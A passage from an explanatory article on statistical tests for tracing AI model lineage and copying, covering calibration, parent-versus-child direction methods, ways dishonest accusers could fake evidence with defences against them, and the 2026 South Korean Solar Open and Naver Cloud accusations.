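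The p-values do not appear to be distributed as a valid test's should be. Across the Llama-style models and a second set of Qwen-style models, the researchers made eight comparisons between a trained model and the wrong seed. With internal representations, three of the eight p-values were below 0.04. With the models' output scores, all eight were above 0.48, and two independent models that had trained further reached 0.999 and 1.000. The likely cause is that the test compares real models with tables of random numbers, when it should compare them with independent models. Eight comparisons are too few to settle the matter, but anyone using this test as evidence should first run it on many independent models.

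The signal also weakens with further training. In tests against Llama 2-7B, the p-value was 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna 1.5, which was fine-tuned on 370 million tokens, and 0.002 for Code Llama, which was fine-tuned on 500 billion.

An accused developer could use the method in their own defence. If the suspect model matches the initial weights from the developer's own seed, and the protected model started from a different seed, that is good evidence that the developer trained from scratch. The method cannot help when both sides used the same seed, because a copy of the protected model would match those initial weights too. The owner can then test for the training order instead. A copy should show traces of the owner's order, but a model trained from the same initial weights on separately shuffled data will not.

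Sharing a seed is also unlikely to be an offence. Tong and colleagues remark that seeds have "no clear copyright status".

### Shared components

A borrowed component can be equally misleading. To save some training, a developer could copy the embedding table (the matrix with one row of numbers per token) from a public model and start everything else from random weights. Comparing the embedding tables would then give a tiny p-value, even though almost all of the new model was the developer's own work.

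The hybrid StripedHyena-Nous-7B, whose first MLP showed no link to Mistral-7B, had p-values of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for its embedding table and 0.010 for the first block's attention output matrix. The embeddings alone would show that the two models were related but not how much they had in common. Testing each component separately lets the owner make an accurate claim, such as "the models share an embedding table and some attention layers".

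### Calibrating a tool on models of known parentage

Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA in July 2026 as a tool that anyone can run on a public model. Instead of downloading a 15-gigabyte model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of samples from fixed positions in the weights. It then compares the samples with those of 37 well-known base models, using four measures:

- how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer;
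- the networks' small normalisation and bias vectors;
- the cosine similarity of the sampled weights;
- the largest singular values.

A simple statistical model combines the four measures into a score between 0 and 1. The tool names a parent only if the score is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it abstains and reports that the evidence is "suggestive, not conclusive". If it cannot compute a measure, for example because the matrices have different shapes, it uses the average for unrelated models, so missing data cannot push the score towards a positive result.

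To measure the error rate, Bin Adil and Aamir built LineageBench, a set of 15 suspect models from six families. They established each model's parentage using technical reports, release notes and other documentation from the organisations that published the models, rather than the Hugging Face labels that the tool is meant to check. The suspects include community fine-tunes, official chat versions, models with long further training, a model with a history of merging, and a quantised copy.

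The researchers scored 13 of the suspects against eight candidate parents. The tool matched all 13 to the right parent, with scores of 0.94 or higher. They also scored 107 wrong pairings of models from different families, and none reached 0.90. They write that no pair landed in the abstention range, but the highest score among the wrong pairings was 0.66, which is inside that range, so the tool would have abstained on that pair, as intended.

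The other two suspects were outside the scored set because the researchers expected the tool to fail on them. One was the quantised copy. The tool could not read its compressed weights and abstained on them, but still ranked the right parent first. The other was SOLAR-10.7B, which has 48 layers to its parent's 32. The tool reported "no match" along with the difference in layer count. A reader who saw only "no match" would mistake SOLAR for an independent model.

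No errors in 107 pairs is a good result, but the true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 2.8%, 107 independent pairs would still produce no errors about one time in twenty. At that rate, screening the 9,900 independent models in the earlier example would produce about 270 false alarms. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same few models appear in many of the pairs. The negatives also come from different families, so they do not include twins like the two OLMo models.

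When researchers calibrate a test on example pairs of models, the number of independent pairs limits how low a false-positive rate they can demonstrate. As a rule of thumb, *n* independent trials without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a false-positive rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million independent pairs without a false accusation. No collection of language models provides nearly that many, so only a test with a proof of its validity can support a rate that low.

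Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the tool's score on artificial examples. The score is not a p-value or the probability of copying in a particular dispute, and they warn that 13 real derivatives are too few to check whether a score of 0.94 means a 94% probability. They treat the ranking of candidates and the verdicts as the reliable outputs. A positive result reads "weights are statistically consistent with derivation from" the parent, and the tool prints the scores of unrelated models alongside it.

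### Choosing the result after seeing the data

The error rates so far assume that the accuser ran one test and reported the result. A Llama-type model with 7 billion weights has 32 blocks. An accuser who tests each block and reports only the lowest p-value will get one below 0.05 for 1 − 0.95³² = 81% of independent models. Trying four statistics on every block makes a p-value below 0.05 almost certain.

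An accuser could report only one of the sixteen results for the OLMo twins, the double matching after 18 billion tokens, and present a p-value of 0.027 for two independent models. Multiplying by sixteen to correct for all the results raises the p-value to 0.43, but readers can make this correction only if they know about the other fifteen. Choosing which component of a network to test raises the same problem. The 2026 accusation against the South Korean model Solar Open relied on one small part of the network's weights.

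The simplest protection is for the accuser to publish the full procedure before comparing the models. It should name the files, the statistic, the layers, the input texts, the threshold and the random seed for any shuffled copies. Without a fixed seed, someone with a borderline result could draw new copies until the p-value dropped below the threshold. Wu and colleagues took a similar precaution by choosing their 250 prompts before computing any similarity and not changing them afterwards.

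A tester who does not know in advance which layers will be informative has two valid options. The first is to use the similarity of the best-matching layer as the statistic in the shuffling test. The p-value remains exact as long as the tester also picks the best layer separately for every shuffled copy. The second is to try different methods on the odd-numbered blocks, choose one, and apply it once to the even-numbered blocks. This works for the matching tests because their p-values for different blocks are independent when the models are independent.

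### Fabricated evidence

A dishonest accuser can do worse than select favorable results. The proof behind the shuffling test protects the owner against anything the suspect's maker may have done, but it assumes that the protected model itself was not manipulated.

An accuser who can read the suspect's weights could make an independent suspect look fine-tuned from their own model, provided the two models have the same architecture. The accuser would pair up the hidden units of the two models as well as possible, then store their own model's units in the matching order, which doesn't change that model's answers. In the earlier example with three hidden units, the independent suspect scored 3 against the protected model's real order A, B, C, and p was 0.5. The order B, C, A scored 6, the highest of the six possible orders. An accuser who stored the units in that order and claimed it was the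 original would get p = 1/6, the lowest value possible with three units. With 11,008 units, every unit would pair with its supposed counterpart, and the matching test would give a p-value near zero for two unrelated models.

The accuser can do this only after seeing the suspect's weights, so a cryptographic hash of the protected model's weights, published with a reliable date before the suspect's release, prevents it. If the owner did not publish a hash, a copy that somebody else downloaded before that release serves the same purpose. The double matching is a useful second check because the order of the units does not affect it.

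Evidence from queries is easier to fake, and timestamping it does not always prevent this. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied schemes in which an owner shows a judge unusual inputs and the answers that only the protected model and its copies should give. The judge accepts the claim if the suspect gives enough of those answers and the owner's evidence has an earlier timestamp than the suspect model.

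A dishonest accuser can frame a competitor using adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Such images often fool other classifiers that learned the same task. The accuser trains a model and a few independent ones, alters 100 images until all of these models give the same wrong labels, and timestamps the images. When a competitor later releases a classifier for the task, it will probably make many of the same mistakes, which the accuser presents as proof of theft.

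The attack worked on all six schemes tested when the judge used a moderate threshold, and on five of the six with the strictest one. In one experiment on small photographs, the accused model had a different architecture and different training images from the accuser's, yet it gave the planted answer to 94% of the images, when the moderate threshold for that scheme was 29%. The researchers also produced false proof that they owned the model behind Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which matched 68% of their planted answers when 42% would have been enough. Preparing the images took between 9 and 19 minutes, plus the time to train the extra models. The accuser needs data similar to the suspect's training data but no access to the suspect model.

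*FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar attacks on three methods that compare models' answers to test inputs. After the attacks, independent models were about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer. These experiments used image classifiers, but optimised prompts for language models may have the same weakness. ProFLingo's prompts worked on a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers consider independent, even though nobody was trying to cause a false match.

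Timestamps still make this fraud easier to detect. An accuser who can query the suspect first can craft inputs that fool only that model, but one who must commit to the inputs before the suspect exists needs inputs that fool almost any model for the task. The judge can then run them on several independently trained models, and should reject the claim if the inputs also flag those models as stolen. Liu and colleagues add that the judge should limit the number of disputes each accuser can bring, because an accuser could otherwise use repeated claims to learn how the judge's models behave and design inputs that don't fool them.

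The judge can also generate the inputs so that the accuser cannot manipulate them. For fingerprints that an owner extracts from a finished model, the judge needs to do this only when a dispute arises, as long as the owner timestamped the model. In 2023, however, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp. Generating the inputs does not help with dataset inference, because the accuser supplies the training data and can alter it beforehand. With any method, Liu and colleagues recommend fixing the threshold before any claim arrives and applying it to all claims.

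## Telling a parent from a child or a sibling

Independence between two models' weights is symmetric, so a tester who rejects it learns that the models share a history, but not which one came first. The suspect may be a fine-tune of the protected model, or both may descend from a third model. The protected model may also be a fine-tune of the suspect, in which case the accuser is the one who copied.

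Most similarity scores are symmetric too, meaning they stay the same when the two models are swapped. Examples are the distance between the models' weights, the cosine similarity of their hidden units and the share of prompts on which they agree. *Training Leaves Traces* describes its lineage score as symmetric, and Zhang and Goldstein state that MDIR cannot put related models in order.

Qiu and colleagues define an ancestor as a model from which the suspect was made, but their procedure measures only how close each candidate is to the suspect. A fine-tune of the suspect could be just as close as an ancestor. Their benchmark could not reveal this problem because each candidate set contained only the suspect's true ancestors and randomly chosen unrelated models.

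### Three related models

Suppose two companies separately fine-tune a base model A, producing B and C. An independence test flags all three pairs as related, including B and C, although neither company used the other's model.

Any of the three models could be the root of the family tree. The other two could both be its children, or they could descend from it in a chain, in either order, so there are nine possible trees. The test result is consistent with all nine, and with trees in which all three models descend from a fourth that the tester has never seen.

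The distances between the weights narrow this down. Suppose that fine-tuning moved B a distance of 3 from A and moved C a distance of 4, in directions at right angles to each other. B and C are then 5 apart. The two shortest links are A–B and A–C, which puts A in the middle and leaves three trees:

- A is the parent of both B and C;
- B is the parent of A, and A is the parent of C;
- C is the parent of A, and A is the parent of B.

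Distances between models cannot distinguish a parent from a child or a sibling. If B were the base model, A a fine-tune of B, and C a fine-tune of A, the distances between them could also be 3, 4 and 5.

### Early methods

*Neural Lineage* (2024), by Runpeng Yu and Xinchao Wang, trains a detector to pick a child's parent from a list of candidates. The user has to specify which models are parents and which are children. The same researchers' *Neural Phylogeny* (2025) also predicts which model is the parent. Under its simplest rule, the parent is the model with the smaller overall weights.

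In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) reconstruct whole trees from weights alone. Their method, MoTHer, links models whose weights are close and decides which is the parent by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a set of numbers contains many extreme values. In their experiments, kurtosis rose almost steadily during general training and fell during specialised fine-tuning, so in a family of fine-tunes the root should have the highest value. MoTHer then finds the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links whose direction contradicts the kurtosis. On 105 fully fine-tuned image classifiers from five families, 94% of the links were right.

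MoTHer requires the tester to label each model as the product of general or specialised training, and changing this label swaps the inferred parent and child. Horwitz and colleagues applied the rule for general training to Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, because each version was a better general model than the last. In a dispute over which model was fine-tuned from the other, the two sides would probably also disagree about the label.

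Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, tried MoTHer on ten pre-trained image classifiers with twelve descendants each. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.82 when the descendants were snapshots from a single fine-tuning run. The score fell to 0.09 when the random seed of the fine-tuning varied, and to 0 when the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, varied. Accuracy stayed near 99% throughout, but this means little because only 120 of the 16,770 possible directed links were real. Predicting no links at all would have been 99.3% accurate.

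The position paper *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) proposes a directed graph of all public models, in which a path from one model to another shows descent. The atlas would identify parents only as reliably as the method used to decide which way each link points. In the largest published test with language models, the weight-size rule of Neural Phylogeny got the direction right in 76.9% of decisions and MoTHer's kurtosis in 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. A later method reached 95.3% on the same test.

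### Witness Overlap

That method is Witness Overlap, which Li and colleagues published in September 2026. They divide tracing a model's origins into two stages. The first is collecting a family of related models, which they leave to existing tools such as the prompt-agreement test from Nikolić's team. In the second, Witness Overlap takes a pair known to be parent and child and uses a third member of the family, the witness, to decide which is which.

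For models A and B with witness W, the tester stands at A, so to speak, and measures the angle between the direction to B and the direction to W:

overlap(A; B, W) = (B − A)·(W − A) / (‖B − A‖ × ‖W − A‖)

The tester calculates this overlap for each weight matrix and averages the results, then does the same from B. The model with the lower overlap is the predicted parent. Two fine-tunes of one parent usually move away from it in unrelated directions, so the overlap at the parent is near 0. From a child, the parent and the other child lie in roughly the same direction, so the overlap is higher.

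In the example with distances 3, 4 and 5, the overlap is 0 at A, 0.6 at B and 0.8 at C. By this rule, A is the parent of both B and C. On real language models, the average overlap was 0.02 at the parent and 0.55 at the child.

Li and colleagues prove when the rule works for a single comparison. Let *u* be the child's update (its weights minus the parent's) and *v* the witness's update. The rule is right exactly when

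ρ < λ/2

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between *u* and *v*, and λ is the length of *u* divided by the length of *v*. The condition has a simple geometric meaning. The squared distance from witness to child is ‖*v* − *u*‖², which exceeds ‖*v*‖² exactly when ‖*u*‖² > 2*u*·*v*, and this is the same inequality. For a single matrix, then, the rule names whichever model is closer to the witness as the parent.

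The three distances are symmetric, so the direction comes from assuming that the witness branches off from the parent, not from the child. If the true tree is the chain from B to A to C, the triangle has the same shape and the rule still wrongly gives A as the parent of B. Li and colleagues put three successive fine-tunes in the right order in all five chains they built, but they used a different score and took the base model as given.

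The main test used 176 language models in 16 families. Each family has one base model and several models that their developers' Hugging Face pages describe as fine-tunes. The 160 parent-child pairs gave 1,542 combinations of pair and witness.

| Task | Cosine overlap | Variant using the main directions of each update | Weight-size rule | MoTHer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, one witness | 95.3% | 93.5% | 76.9% | 74.4% |
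| Finding the root of a family | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

Averaging over all available witnesses raised the two versions' accuracy at identifying direction to 99.4% and 100%. Nearly every pair consisted of a base model and its direct descendant, so these figures do not measure how often the method would fail in a tree with several generations.

In some of the 73 errors that the cosine version made with one witness, the child had barely changed from its parent. For one small model, a witness's update was almost 100,000 times as long as the child's. Six errors involve three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, posted by different accounts, whose updates have equal lengths and a cosine of at least 0.9999. Separate fine-tuning from the listed base model is unlikely to produce such a close match. The three may all have started from an intermediate model that their pages omit, or some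 may be copies of others, in which case the label is wrong or incomplete.

To tell siblings from a parent and child, the tester looks at the smaller of the two overlaps. In the example, B and C have overlaps of 0.6 and 0.8 when A is the witness, and two high values suggest siblings. A and B have overlaps of 0 and 0.6 when C is the witness, and the low value suggests a parent and child. Li and colleagues set the threshold between low and high on some model families and applied it to others. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair, was 82.4%. An error rate above one in six is high for a test meant to distinguish someone who copied an owner's model from someone who started from the same base model.

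Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the first stage wrongly includes an unrelated model in a family. They added each of the 11 models in the Llama 3-8B family to the Mistral-7B family, one at a time, and then did the reverse, which gave 22 contaminated families. Both versions still found the right root in all 22 and, using all witnesses, the right direction for all 220 parent-child combinations. With one witness, the cosine version was right 97.5% of the time. This is a mild test, because the unrelated model was the witness in only one in ten of the single-witness decisions, and they do not claim that the method tolerates several unrelated models.

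The method also compares weights position by position, so if a copier shuffled the hidden units, the differences between models would be meaningless unless the tester matched the units first. Li and colleagues did not test deliberate tampering. They did find that storing the child's weights with less precision did not reduce accuracy, and that with one witness the method still placed a merge of two siblings below their common root in about 96% to 97% of decisions.

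### Reconstructing a tree from probabilities

An owner without the weights can use a different asymmetry. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its fine-tuning examples, and a child inherits much of that increase from its parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., November 2026) uses this effect to build directed trees. The tester needs the models' probabilities for chosen texts and a list of every task used to fine-tune any model in the family.

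For a possible parent *f*, a possible child *m* and a task, they define the deviation δ(*f* → *m*) as the average log-probability per token that *m* assigns to the task's examples, minus the average under *f*. Swapping the models reverses its sign. If *f* is the parent, the deviation should be clearly positive for one task, the one used to make *m*, and near zero for the rest. A grandparent should give at least two positive tasks, and a sibling or descendant at least one negative one. The score for each possible link is

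*s*(*f* → *m*) = largest δ − max(second-largest δ, |smallest δ|)

Suppose B's fine-tuning on mathematics raised its average log-probability on mathematics examples by 0.5, and C's fine-tuning on summaries raised its average log-probability on summaries by 0.4.

| Possible parent | Score with A as child | Score with B as child | Score with C as child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | −0.5 | – | −0.1 |
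| C | −0.4 | 0.1 | – |

The tree with A as the parent of B and C has a total score of 0.9, while the chain from B to A to C, which Witness Overlap could not exclude, has a total of −0.1. The tester supplies a root, and TRACE-Edge, the main version of the method, finds the tree below it with the highest total score. Another version, TRACE-Set, lists the tasks on which each model beats the root and looks for a parent whose list is the same except that it lacks one task.

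Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each from Llama and Qwen base models. They measured how often each method found a model's parent, first with the fine-tuning examples and then with similar examples that the models had not seen.

| Method | Fine-tuning examples | Similar unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Set | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| TRACE-Edge | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Linking the models whose answers agree most | 0.62 | 0.51 |
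| Calling every model a child of the root | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The drop in the last column matters because an accused company is unlikely to hand over its fine-tuning data. With unseen examples, TRACE-Edge identified only 23% of the parents in trees based on Llama 3.1-8B, while calling every model a child of the root identifies 33%.

The method also assumes that no intermediate model is missing. If nobody supplies the root, the tester can guess that it is the model whose fit varies least from task to task. This guess was right for 22 of the 25 trees using fine-tuning examples and for 15 using unseen ones. Once a tree's links are known, its root fixes the direction of every link, so supplying the root settles much of the question of direction. In the same experiments, weight distances recovered every link without probabilities. The method is therefore most useful for a family whose base model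 is undisputed and whose weights are unavailable, for example when a customer wants to check a contractor's account of how it made a series of models.

### Checking the fine-tuning trajectory

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, published in January, start from the idea that what a child kept from its parent, together with what it lost, should add up to the parent. To represent the lost part, they build a third network from the weights of the claimed parent P and child C:

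θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C

Here θ₀ stands for the weights the parent's own training started from. The tester runs all three networks on the same inputs. Small trained networks convert the responses into lists of numbers and combine the child's list with the third network's. The score is the cosine similarity between this combination and the parent's list. It depends on which model is treated as the parent and which as the child, because the formula subtracts one from the other and Shang and colleagues trained the scorer on pairs labelled as parent and child.

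Among small image classifiers, scores fell with each generation. They were around 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 therefore detects related models, and a threshold of 0.7 identifies direct parents. On Llama 3.1 models, the method detected 97% of related pairs with 2% false positives, while Neural Phylogeny detected 80% with 33% false positives.

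Shang and colleagues also tested false lineage claims, in which someone presents their model as the parent of a successful model to gain undeserved credit. The claimant might, for example, hold a copy of the real grandparent. The AUC for separating true parents from false ones was 0.999 and 0.952 on two families of image classifiers, 0.990 on image generators and 0.977 on Llama models. For the language models, they used siblings in place of grandparents, reasoning that both are two rounds of fine-tuning from the child. The Llama result is therefore evidence that the score can tell parents from siblings, but weaker evidence that it can tell parents from grandparents.

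These experiments do not settle the case in which a copier claims that their model is the parent of the one they copied. In the false claims that Shang and colleagues describe, the supposed parent is a grandparent, another indirect relative or an unrelated model. Their supporting theorem assumes that only a true descendant differs from its parent by something that behaves like a fine-tuning update. If the two models trade places, the difference is the same update with its sign reversed, and the proof does not show why the reversed update would fail to behave like a fine-tuning update. The language-model tests also used the published Llama 3.1-8B weights as θ₀, so the tester already knew a common ancestor of both models.

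### Evidence with a controlled error rate

MoTHer, Witness Overlap, the two TRACE methods and the trajectory score give no p-value for direction. Their developers report accuracy on collections they chose or built. An accuracy of 95.3% on documented Hugging Face families is not the probability that a particular verdict is right. Disputed models may differ from those families in ways that cause errors, because someone may have hidden an intermediate model or altered the weights.

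To control the error rate, a tester needs a random choice that one developer made and that only later models can inherit. The order of the training texts is suitable because each developer who continues a model's training shuffles new data, whereas parent and child both carry the effects of the initial weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the suspect is independent of the owner's randomised training run. This is true of the owner's parent model, which existed before the shuffle, and of a sibling, which somebody trained separately. Only a model that inherited something from the owner's run should give a small p-value more often than chance.

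If all three developers in the example kept a record of the training they did themselves, the traces should appear as follows.

| Record of training order | Trace in A | Trace in B | Trace in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B's fine-tuning | No | Yes | No |
| C's fine-tuning | No | No | Yes |

If the chain ran from B to A to C, B's order would instead appear in all three models and A's in A and C. Each of the nine trees has its own pattern. If all three models came from an unseen fourth, each record would leave a trace only in its own model.

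The guarantee protects the original developer if a copier accuses them of copying. If B's maker tested A against the order of B's own fine-tuning data, p would be 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. This holds only if the record of that order is genuine, covers only training that the accuser did, and contains an order that the other developer could not have obtained elsewhere.

Failing to find a trace is much weaker evidence than finding one. The published experiments used the order of long pre-training runs and needed at least tens of thousands of texts. A fine-tuning run may include only a few thousand, so B's order might be undetectable even in B. In practice, the useful result is a small p-value when the suspect is tested against the owner's pre-training order.

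A planted fingerprint with randomly drawn secret answers gives the same protection, because the marked model's parent and siblings cannot have inherited answers that its owner chose later.

Without such records, the tester has to rely on dates and saved copies. Release dates settled that Miqu came from Llama 2 and not the reverse. But a release date shows only that a model existed by then, and its developer may have had it for months. If A appeared in January and B in March, B's maker can still claim that A came from a leaked or stolen early version of B. A dated cryptographic hash of B's weights from before January would support that claim.

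Checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, are stronger evidence. If A's developer trained it from random weights, they should have checkpoints from halfway through pre-training, and an independence test should link these to A, B and C. A company that started from the finished A would have no checkpoints of its own from that period, and its earliest one would already closely resemble A. A neutral expert can also restart training from one checkpoint with the recorded data and see whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint, much as the reproduction of Pythia's 2.8-billion-weight model did. That comparison has no established false-positive rate either, and a forger with enough computing power might construct a plausible sequence. Checkpoints are therefore most convincing when their developer published hashes of them before the dispute began.

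## Weighing three public accusations of copying

In South Korea in January 2026, the head of one AI company accused another, the start-up Upstage, of copying a Chinese model. The accuser had misread a statistic and apologised; checkpoints and training logs helped to end the dispute. A few days later Naver Cloud, a larger South Korean company, confirmed that it had reused part of a different Chinese model. Huawei had denied a similar accusation in July 2025, and the published evidence does not show who was right.

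### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

Upstage released Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025 as one of five teams in a government programme to build a South Korean AI model. The newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reports that the programme will cost more than 200 billion won over five years. The teams have to build their models from scratch. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry judges this by evidence such as random initial weights and a complete training record, and reusing any pre-trained weights disqualifies a model.

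Within two days Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of Sionic AI, wrote on LinkedIn that Upstage appeared to have submitted a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The accusation was plausible because Upstage had openly built SOLAR-10.7B from Mistral-7B, and its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, acknowledged that the more recent Solar Pro 2 also started from a Mistral model.

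Ko's main evidence was the LayerNorm weights. Each block of the network applies LayerNorm twice, before the attention part and before the MLP. LayerNorm brings the numbers in the shared list to a standard size, then multiplies each position by its own learned factor. The list has 4,096 positions in both Solar and GLM, so each LayerNorm step has 4,096 factors. Ko reported a cosine similarity of 0.989 between the two models' factors, where an independent model of similar structure should score about 0.38. Ko concluded that Upstage had kept these weights from GLM and retrained the rest.

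Press reports disagree about the similarity figure. Dong-A Ilbo gives 0.989, while KoreaTechDesk and Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* give 96.8%, which the latter says applied to "certain sections". Ko took down the original report, but Sionic AI's revised version, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives the original claim as 0.99. In the new analysis, the cosine similarity reaches 0.99 in the best-matching layer and averages 0.95 over all 47 layers compared. The 0.989 therefore probably came from the most similar layer or layers, and the 0.968 may be an average over selected layers. Neither number is very informative without the similarity between unrelated models for comparison.

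### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

LayerNorm factors usually start at 1 and stay positive during training. Two lists of positive numbers that vary little around their averages point in nearly the same direction, whatever the pattern within each list. Suppose that two unrelated models have these five factors:

*a* = (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 0.8)

*b* = (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9)

Multiplying the numbers position by position and adding the products gives 5.00, and the squared lengths of the lists are 5.10 and 5.14, so the cosine similarity is 5.00/√(5.10 × 5.14) ≈ 0.977. The Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average. Both averages are 1, so the lists become (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1). The products are now 0.02, −0.02, 0, −0.02 and 0.02, which sum to 0, so the Pearson correlation is exactly 0.

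The two measures are related by a simple formula. If *r* is the Pearson correlation, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the standard deviations of the two lists divided by their averages, then

cosine similarity = (1 + *c*₁*c*₂*r*) / √((1 + *c*₁²)(1 + *c*₂²))

When both lists vary by 10% around their averages, uncorrelated lists have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and even perfectly opposed lists (*r* = −1) score 0.98. Uncorrelated lists score 0.95, the average between Solar and GLM, when their factors vary by about 23%. For uncorrelated lists to score 0.38, the factors would have to vary by more than their average.

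Sionic AI's revised analysis adds the comparisons that were missing from the first. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE also has 4,096 positions and has no known connection to either of the other models. The American company Prime Intellect fine-tuned INTELLECT-3 from GLM-4.5-Air.

| Pair | Related? | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 on average, 0.99 in the best layer | 0.01 |
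| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | No | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | No | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Upstage made the same point at its public session, where Kim said that Llama 3-8B and Phi-3.5-MoE also score about 99%. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a Pearson correlation of about ±1/√4,096 ≈ ±0.016 by chance, so the value for Solar and GLM is not unusual.

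A Pearson correlation of 1.00 for INTELLECT-3 would prove little if its developers had frozen the LayerNorm weights during fine-tuning. Sionic AI checked and found that fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the LayerNorm factors in the first three layers and fewer than 10% in most of the later ones. The method can therefore recognise an ordinary derivative whose LayerNorm weights had some further training.

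Copied layers might also be in different positions, for example if layer 10 of Solar came from layer 12 of GLM. Sionic AI compared all 47 × 47 pairs of layers. The average Pearson correlation was 0.0130 for layers in the same position and 0.0108 for the other pairs, so no layer of Solar had a recognisable counterpart in GLM.

Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, commented at the time that Pearson correlation is the sensible choice for normalisation layers because developers initialise them in standard ways. But the more basic mistake was the baseline, because cosine similarity and Pearson correlation would have given the same p-value in the shuffling test. Shuffling the 4,096 positions of GLM's factors changes neither their average nor their spread, so only *r* changes in the formula, and the two measures rank the shuffled copies in the same order. In the five-number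 example, every reordering of *b* has a cosine similarity between 0.955 and 0.998, and the real value of 0.977 is in the middle of that range. If Ko had compared 0.989 with the scores of shuffled copies of GLM, most of those scores would probably have been about 0.99 too.

The new figures contradict Ko's theory that Upstage kept GLM's LayerNorm weights. Solar's factors also average 0.3 to 0.4, while GLM's and INTELLECT-3's average about 1. The figures do not rule out every kind of copying, since a copier could reorder the shared list and bring the Pearson correlation close to zero. Sionic AI itself concludes that LayerNorm weights alone cannot decide the question and recommends methods such as HuRef that use much more of the network.

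Upstage also argued that LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model. The arithmetic is right, because 48 blocks with two LayerNorm steps of 4,096 factors each have 393,216 factors out of about 100 billion weights. This is the share of Solar's weights that Ko compared with GLM's, and Kim said that even those weights were not the same. KoreaTechDesk misreported it as the share that matched and described the other 99.9996% as "statistically unique". The small share is a weak defence, because a Pearson correlation of 1.00 between 393,216 learned factors and GLM's would have been strong evidence that Upstage had reused at least that component.

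### Training logs as evidence

On 2 January Kim held a public session in Seoul, which Upstage streamed on YouTube, and presented intermediate checkpoints and the training record. Upstage had logged the training with Weights & Biases, a widely used outside service for tracking experiments. According to ZDNet Korea, people in the industry consider its logs hard to alter. In the logs, the loss started high and fell gradually, while the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test rose. Kim said that the training had taken three months.

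The start of a loss curve is the most informative part. A network with random weights gives every token roughly equal probability. Solar's vocabulary has about 196,000 tokens, so if it was trained from scratch, its loss should have begun near ln 196,000 ≈ 12.2. A trained model such as GLM would have a loss of perhaps 2 or 3 on ordinary text, and further training would start near that level. Replacing the embeddings, as Ko suspected Upstage of doing, would raise the initial loss, but it should then fall much faster than in a network trained from scratch.

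Dong-A Ilbo adds that bringing in another model partway through would break the regular shape of the curves. That is plausible for a sudden change, but the curves describe only the logged run. A dishonest company could log a genuine run from random weights and release a different model. The checkpoints can supply the missing evidence if an independence test links an early one to the released model but not to GLM.

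Other allegations concerned code and the tokenizer. Reddit users and Ko pointed to traces of GLM in Solar's inference code, the software that runs the finished model. According to ZDNet Korea, the code was for a 48-layer model but included a special case for a layer number that only makes sense in a 46-layer model like GLM. Upstage replied that developers routinely adapt shared open-source code to keep their models compatible with common tools. It also acknowledged that it had been careless about the licence notice, which it corrected after the dispute began. Reused inference code does not show that the weights were reused, because anyone can run the same code with newly trained weights.

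Critics suggested that Upstage had made Solar's tokenizer by adding 45,000 tokens to GLM's 151,000. Kim answered that the two vocabularies shared only about 80,000 tokens, around 40% of Solar's, and that related models should share more than 70%. Anyone can check the overlap because both vocabularies are public.

Lee reports in *솔라 오픈, '프롬 스크래치' 모델…허위 사실에 강력 대응* that after taking down the report, Ko attributed the similarities to nearly identical architecture and training code. Upstage replied that developers of open models do not usually publish their training code, so there was nothing to copy. On 3 January Ko apologised to Kim, Upstage and others in the industry for the abruptness of the accusation, explaining that the model's national importance had seemed to justify going public before further internal checks and cross-verification. The technical correction came in the revised analysis,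 which found Solar and GLM no more alike than independent models.

### Naver Cloud's vision encoder

By 6 January developers were making a similar comparison for a model from another of the five teams, Naver Cloud. Its HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think accepts images as well as text, using a vision encoder to turn each image into numbers that the language model can process. The developers found a cosine similarity of 99.5% and a Pearson correlation of 98.9% between the encoder's weights and those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family.

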